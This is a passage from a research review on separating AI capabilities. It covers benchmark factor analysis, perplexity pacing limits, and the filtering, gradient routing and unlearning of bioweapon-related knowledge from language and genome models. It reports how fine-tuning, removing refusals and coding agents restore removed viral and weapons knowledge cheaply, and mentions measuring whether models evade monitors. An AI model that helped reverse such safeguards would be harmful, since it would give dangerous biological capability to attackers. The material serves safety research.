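But the general factor does not explain everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index and found that the first component captured only about half of the variance. The share is probably lower than in the other studies because Epoch's benchmarks, which include video, computer games and operating a desktop computer, are more varied. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made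 the data look more orderly than they are.

The second component was much smaller. It gave positive weight to office tasks, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to understanding video and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch found the component only borderline significant when compared with random data, though noise alone would be unlikely to separate the models by developer.

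Epoch describes two kinds of world that could produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the skills are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

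Claude's mathematics scores have since caught up. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had usually been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general score would predict. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the hardest tier, on which Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent in early 2026.

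Anthropic presumably worked on mathematics in the meantime, since a rise in general ability would not by itself close a gap between the two scores. The weakness was temporary, but a temporary gap may be enough for differential development. Nobody was trying to keep Claude bad at mathematics, though, so the episode is little evidence of how long a deliberate gap would last.

### When a safety test measures general ability

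*Safetywashing* (2024) applied the same reasoning to benchmarks meant to measure safety. Across dozens of models, scores on many of these benchmarks rose with both general capability and the amount of computation used in training. A developer can therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

A test of truthfulness might ask factual questions that people often get wrong. A model that knows more will answer more of them correctly, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. As a remedy, *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

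A claim that a developer has brought a helpful skill forward should have to pass a similar test. Suppose a forecasting benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on general ability. When general ability rises by one standard deviation, the forecasting score should rise by 0.9 standard deviations with no special effort, and hacking will probably have risen too. Only a gain beyond 0.9 would show that the developer had favoured forecasting. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* now provides the kind of figures this comparison requires, giving models separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as a general score.

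This standard is stricter than the one in *Safetywashing* in one way and looser in another. A skill such as checking proofs can reduce risk even if it tracks general ability perfectly, but then it doesn't arrive any earlier than the dangers it is meant to address.

### Why correlations cannot settle the question

All of these studies describe models that developers trained on similar data for similar customers. If mathematics and hacking had nothing in common, but every developer spent a tenth of its budget on each, developers with larger budgets would have models that were better at both, and the correlation would be close to 1. If one developer then stopped paying for hacking data, its next model would be good at mathematics and bad at hacking. The original scores could look the same if both skills depended on a shared underlying ability, but then dropping the hacking data would make little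 difference.

The choice of models makes this worse. Epoch's component analysis included only models with at least eight benchmark scores, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, would have been excluded. Systems with very uneven abilities are the best evidence that one skill can improve without the others, and these studies mostly leave them out. Skills do not always rise together even in general-purpose models. Olmo 3, for example, is far better at mathematics than its predecessor but worse at recalling facts.

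Someone who believes in the deep world can accept all of this and still doubt that withholding data will work for long. A model that reasons well can often work out what it was never taught, especially if a user supplies a manual or the source code. The one-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much general ability would make up for the missing data. With a loading of 0.9, the specific part of a skill has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. Suppose a developer withholds so much hacking data that the specific part falls by two of those standard deviations, a loss of 0.87. General ability then has to rise by only 0.87 ÷ 0.9, or slightly less than one standard deviation, to restore the skill, so withholding the data would have delayed the skill without preventing it.

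This calculation assumes that the loading stays at 0.9 after the developer changes the training data, which a table of existing models' scores can't confirm. The assumption probably holds better for some skills than for others. A model that reasons well can find a flaw in code it is shown, but it can't deduce a laboratory measurement that appears only in documents it has never seen. Experiments that remove weapons documents or hacking tasks from training test the assumption directly, as do studies of whether training on mathematics improves other skills.

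### A limit on general ability: the perplexity proposal

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about the same problem. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen, and lower is better. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raising the base of the logarithm to that power gives the perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. OpenAI measures its models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

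Pachocki's view of AI is close to the deep world. He thinks intelligence comes from a single, simpler process, pretraining, and that the many techniques developers use are mostly ways of harnessing it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

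He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called more broadly for limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

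A limit of this kind holds back helpful skills along with dangerous ones. If developers had agreed to stop at 0.80, OpenAI could not have trained the model that made those mathematical discoveries, at least not in the way it did. MacAskill objects to blanket rules for this reason. In a truly deep world, accepting that loss would be worth considering, because developers could not stop the dangerous skills without stopping the rest.

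Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He used OpenAI's figures to show how much loss leaves out, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

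| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, but their scores span 22 points on Epoch's scale, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

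These figures are convincing evidence that perplexity does not fully measure ability. They are weaker evidence that skills can be separated, because the capability score is an average over many benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised o3's average, but that does not show which skills gained most. The figures also fit Rathi and Radford's view that later training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

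Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the size of this problem. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each, and predicted the ECI score from that and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while those of the best open-weight models overall rose by 13.3. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

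The pace has also varied a lot. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was vastly more useful. Perplexity began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. A limit would have had little effect before GPT-5.3 and a large effect from then on.

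Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. They could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

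Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple example of how a company could cheat such a limit. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then make a sudden leap once it was lifted. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could tighten later, and think egregious cheating would probably be noticed.

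Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The last two measurements concern particular dangerous skills, and the final one is close to the skill MacAskill most wants to limit. A developer that could keep those two low would, in principle, have more freedom to improve at everything else, whereas under a limit on perplexity it would gain no extra freedom by doing so.

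## Removing weapons knowledge from language models: Deep Ignorance and its successors

To test directly whether leaving out a skill's training data weakens only that skill, a developer can train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Several groups have done this, mostly with knowledge related to biological weapons or a harmless substitute such as medicine.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

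The best-known experiment is by O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. They wanted a model that lacked dangerous biological knowledge, could not easily be taught it, and was no worse at other tasks.

A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so Deep Ignorance uses a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that experts wrote about biology close to weapons work but harmless in itself. One question is which engineered viruses can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so the researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they measure how probable the model finds each answer without showing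 it the other options, and count the most probable answer as its choice.

Deep Ignorance filters training data in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on threat-related biology. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest, and the filter discards those above a threshold. This second stage keeps harmless documents that the list catches, such as a school textbook that mentions pathogens. Looking up words takes almost no computation, and the classifier, which needs more, only has to read the remaining 8 percent or so. Building and running both stages took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

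The team also tried skipping the classifier and discarding every document the word list caught, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained models with different combinations of the two approaches. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in mid-training. The general score in the table is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

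| Filter | Proxy, options shown (%) | Proxy, answers scored separately (%) | General score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list in pretraining, both stages in mid-training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on either version of the proxy. On the version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the version that showed the models the options, filtering removed only 40 to 50 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because a model that knows some ordinary biology can still rule out a few wrong answers.

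Filtering had little effect on the general score. Two of the filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one, but this is very weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the largest gain came from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after pretraining. Of the methods that do this, O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking the most. It trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until somebody fine-tuned the model. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' weapons knowledge. A company could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting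 a model to its own documents.

Attacks usually defeat safeguards of this kind within a few hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. The models' proxy scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it is still not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and documents with real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect than these harmless ones. Nobody yet knows how much such data an attacker would need. Filtering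 is weak where the data are easy to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored what filtering had removed from models of proteins for about $80 of computing time.

The team also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. They had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and added the rewritten versions to the mid-training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the proxy scores. They suspect these papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

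### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. They prepared 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

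In 2025 the team thought this limit mattered less than it might seem, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. The lead author no longer finds that convincing. O'Brien (2026) writes that the argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time, and that AI agents now give "tremendous uplift" even to someone who already knows how to do the work. An agent can search for the papers, read them and carry out much of the task. O'Brien now worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

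The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### Filtering passages instead of documents

When a dangerous passage appears in an otherwise useful document, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the document and let the model learn from the passage, or discard the useful text too. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from training on English web pages, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French.

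Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They first had to label which tokens were medical, which depends on context, since "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. To do this, they used an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also labelled related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training data.

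They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding text. Compared with document filtering, both methods preserved more of the models' ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability.

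Rathi and Radford measured the effect by dividing the computation used to train the filtered model by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this ratio, the slowdown, was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

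The slowdown grew with the size of the model. A simple formula shows why. Loss usually falls as a power of computation, so suppose it is A·C^(−a) for unfiltered models and B·C^(−b) for filtered ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly on medical text, which means that b is smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

If b were half of a, for example, training with 100 times as much computation would make the slowdown 10 times larger.

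As long as b is above zero, filtered models still learn more medicine as they get larger, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. A developer concerned with a fixed level of danger, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, therefore needs to know the model's absolute ability, which can rise even as the slowdown grows. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, as a share of the computation spent on pretraining them, so the slowdown does not measure how much computation it takes to teach the knowledge back.

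The effect did show up in more practical tests. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss on other subjects. Their free-form answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token removal also made it easier to train the models to refuse medical questions. They refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

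When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text than seems necessary and training a larger model on what remains, but the model loses some general ability.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts of the network

Another approach leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each parameter so that the model predicts that text better. Gradient routing, a method introduced in 2024, blocks some of these adjustments so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

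The version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed through Anthropic's fellowship program is called selective gradient masking. In one experiment they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They reserved a small part of each layer for the subject and then treated the text in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved part.
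- For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- The remaining articles adjusted the whole network as usual.

After training, they set every parameter in the reserved part to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part specialises in biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly adjusts that part too, so deleting it removes most of what the model learned from the passage. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. With an ordinary filter,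 the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

Missing labels are common because good classifiers take a lot of compute to run over trillions of tokens, and classifiers that use less compute make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of its targets, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets.

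On Wikipedia, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general knowledge, but it made training about 5 percent less efficient. The models were tiny, and Shilov and colleagues judged them only by how well they predicted text. Testing anything like weapons knowledge would have required far larger models.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a successor, GRAM, on more realistic data. GRAM adds a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. With filtering, a developer would have to train 16 separate models. A vetted laboratory could get the virology module while everyone else used the model without it.

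Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the data, in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the labels were missing, it worked better than filtering. Roland and colleagues also note the problem with relative measures. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models.

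GRAM combines withholding a capability with restricting access to it. A developer can delete the virology module before publishing the weights, so the public never gets the skill. If it instead keeps the module for vetted customers, the complete model still exists on its servers, where someone could steal it. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

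### Why unlearning after training is weaker

Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Developers using RMU, a widely used method, train a finished model to produce random-looking internal activity on text about the unwanted subject while keeping its activity on other subjects the same. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, and at first it can look more effective than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearned model was initially much worse at medical text than the filtered models.

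The unlearned model regained its medical ability almost immediately when it was fine-tuned. This is likely because unlearning mostly disrupts access to knowledge that remains in the parameters. Fine-tuning only has to repair that access, whereas a model that never saw the text has to learn the subject. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one, as a multiple of what a comparison model needed.

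| Study | Parameters | Method | Compared with | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering whole articles | Unlearning | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Selective gradient masking | Unlearning | 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Filtering whole documents | Unlearning | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Removing tokens | Unlearning | 13 times |

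All of these methods beat unlearning, but the advantage of document filtering ranges from 1.5 times in one study to about 7 times in another. O'Brien and colleagues estimated its advantage over circuit breaking at more than 10 times. The studies used different models, subjects and filters, so there is no single figure for how much protection filtering adds.

Combining the two ideas may work considerably better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and interrupted the training with steps that pushed the model to predict medical text worse. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression seems to last longer when it happens during pretraining. This is a recent result on one fairly harmless subject, and a patient attacker could still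 restore the knowledge, but the gain is much larger than O'Brien and colleagues got from their false papers.

### What developers have done

Anthropic's filtering experiment produced a smaller effect than these. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers for finding the weapons-related text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on a set of test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the entire training data, so they used a much smaller model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. Surprisingly, the second check made the filtering less effective, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. The accuracy scores were apparently misleading because the test documents were AI-written and differed too much from real web pages.

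Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The team found no significant loss on harmless tests. The result is close to what O'Brien and colleagues found when their models were given the answer options, but the unfiltered model scored so near guessing that the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

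It isn't clear how much of this research has reached Anthropic's products. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the filter as earlier work and names refusals and classifiers as Anthropic's current safeguards. Anthropic says that GRAM has not been used in any production model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be".

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models trained on filtered data. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

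Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals and improve its biology skills, and gave it a web browser. They trained another version for hacking.

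The biology version beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. It scored about the same as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Other open-weight models already came close to the biology version on most tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do. OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk.

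This study is a much better guide to the risk of an open release than the model's refusal rate. But comparing each release with the models already available can miss a large rise in risk over many releases if every developer may go slightly beyond the last one.

The study also produced the most discouraging result on filtering. OpenAI's o4-mini has similar general ability to gpt-oss, but OpenAI had not halved its biology data as it had for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology once they had removed its refusals too. It did not, and they concluded that reducing the data had no substantial effect.

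O'Brien has found this hard to reconcile with the positive results, but the interventions were quite different. When a developer halves some datasets, a large model can still learn a fact from the remaining copies. Rathi and Radford's experiment with flipped labels shows that the benefit disappears quickly when a filter misses some of its targets. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so comparing them was not a controlled test. The result suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant text to gain much.

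Outsiders can rarely check whether developers do that. Several large developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it worked. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, as saying of the AI companies, "They are incredibly secretive." More recently, O'Brien said the results of Moonshot's filtering of hacking data looked "pretty weak".

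### Why facts are easier to remove than reasoning

A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen them usually can't deduce it. But a model learns to reason from mathematics, computer code, legal arguments and everything else in its training data. A developer couldn't filter out that skill without removing all the data, which would leave a useless model.

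O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere. Filtering should therefore work best on knowledge that is precise and rare.

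A commenter on O'Brien's posts objects that a sufficiently clever model could reconstruct a dangerous method from general science, using the same abilities that make it useful. None of these experiments rules that out. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size and had no training in extended reasoning, and Rathi and Radford's models were smaller still. The experiments show that a developer can reduce a model's factual knowledge without reducing its general ability, but not how much of the lost skill a more capable model could recover by reasoning. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to "work for a time" but to fail as models improve, and Anthropic warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

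How well filtering works depends largely on where else the missing fact is available. If it is in a public paper, an agent with a search engine can find it in minutes, so filtering mainly protects against people who use the model offline or don't know what to look for. If it exists only in a few restricted documents or in specialists' experience, a model is unlikely to find it by searching or work it out by reasoning.

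## Biological models trained without viruses: ESM3 and Evo 2

Facts about viruses are scattered across the web, but viral genetic sequences are mostly stored in databases that record each sequence's source organism. A developer who trains a model on sequences instead of text can therefore leave out viruses without guessing which documents are dangerous. Two well-known open-weight models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, were trained this way.

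### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Biological models learn from these chains much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, built by the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, predicts the next nucleotide. ESM3, built by EvolutionaryScale, fills in missing parts of proteins. A user can prompt ESM3 with part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function.

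These models learn biology because evolution has already filtered their training data. A mutation that breaks an essential protein rarely survives, so it rarely reaches a database. A model that learns which sequences are common therefore also learns roughly which ones work. To estimate a mutation's effect, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sequence with and without it. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without being trained for that task.

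The models can also write new sequences. Researchers have used Evo to design a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria and might one day treat infections. Its genome had just 11 genes, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. A model that could score mutations and design genomes equally well for human viruses would be far more worrying.

### What the developers left out

EvolutionaryScale kept its largest ESM3 model closed and filtered the training data of the small open one. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), it removed sequences unique to viruses, as well as viral and non-viral sequences on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the second group only as "some proteins" from organisms on the list. EvolutionaryScale also filtered harmful keywords from the part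 of the model that describes what a protein does.

For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues assembled 8.8 trillion nucleotides of DNA from across the tree of life. They kept bacteriophages but left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They worked with outside experts who had warned about misuse after the release of the first Evo model, and wanted to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The exclusion covers much more than human viruses, including those that infect tomatoes and salmon. A broad rule spares the developer from judging which animal viruses might someday infect people, but it makes the model less useful to plant pathologists and vets.

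The developers then checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with the measured effects, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins. When the team tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the output was effectively random. For ESM3-open, Maiwald and colleagues report that the exclusion substantially worsened predictions for viral proteins and barely affected those for other proteins.

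Black and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which they had altered to read shorter sequences, on viruses that infect humans. Its perplexity was about 3.8, barely better than the 4 it would get by guessing at random among the four nucleotides.

These tests compare how well the models perform on viruses and on other organisms. If viruses are harder to predict even without filtering, this comparison overstates the effect of filtering. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether viruses were removed from their training data.

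### A controlled test

Maiwald and colleagues ran that test with ESM-2, an older protein model whose original training data included viral proteins. They trained versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without various sets of viral proteins. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms, excluded 4.8 percent of all entries. The narrowest removed only proteins of human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11 percent.

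The unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral ones. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text.

However, the average combines very different results for different viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. Filtering made almost no difference to how well the models predicted mutations in the family that includes influenza, because the unfiltered models had little skill there to remove. A developer who reports only the average may therefore think a safeguard covers viruses for which it does almost nothing.

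### Restoring the missing ability

Three groups tested whether further training could restore the ability. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, then tested it on 12 others and on SARS-CoV-2. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared the model's scores for mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements.

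| Study | Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Perplexity on unseen human viruses (lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for the bacteriophage control |
| Black and colleagues | Picking out SARS-CoV-2 mutations that evade antibodies (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Wei and colleagues | Correlation with measured effects of mutations | 0.03 | 0.16 | similar for ESM-2, trained with viruses |

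The model clearly regained some ability, but not much. On the 12 unseen viruses, the improvement over the control was not statistically significant, and a purpose-built tool was far better at recognising mutations that evade antibodies. Wei and colleagues also found that the benefit carried over easily to closely related species but poorly to more distant ones.

Evo 2 had some of this ability before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict the effects of mutations from the unchanged model's internal activity, and it worked about as well as their fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that relevant knowledge survived the filtering. But the same method reached about two thirds of the score with Llama, an ordinary language model not trained on genomes, so much of the signal evidently doesn't depend on training in biology. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest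 and Evo 2 "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

Maiwald and colleagues had unfiltered models for comparison, so they could measure recovery properly, and they found it was nearly complete. Recovery cost more for larger models, reaching about $80 for the largest. Larger models also needed more data to recover, even as a share of their training data, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found. Filtering might therefore hold up better in much larger models, but the cost of recovery would have to rise far above $80 before it stopped anyone.

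A lack of machine learning skill used to be another obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a non-expert in biology who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fine-tune Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses and effectively undo the exclusion.

When a model's weights are public, a motivated user can therefore undo the exclusion. Brixi and colleagues warned of this when they released Evo 2, which the Arc Institute says has since been downloaded more than 100,000 times from one site. This doesn't prove that the release was dangerous, because the studies measured how well models predict viral sequences, and nobody has established how those scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

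### The same knowledge for vaccines and weapons

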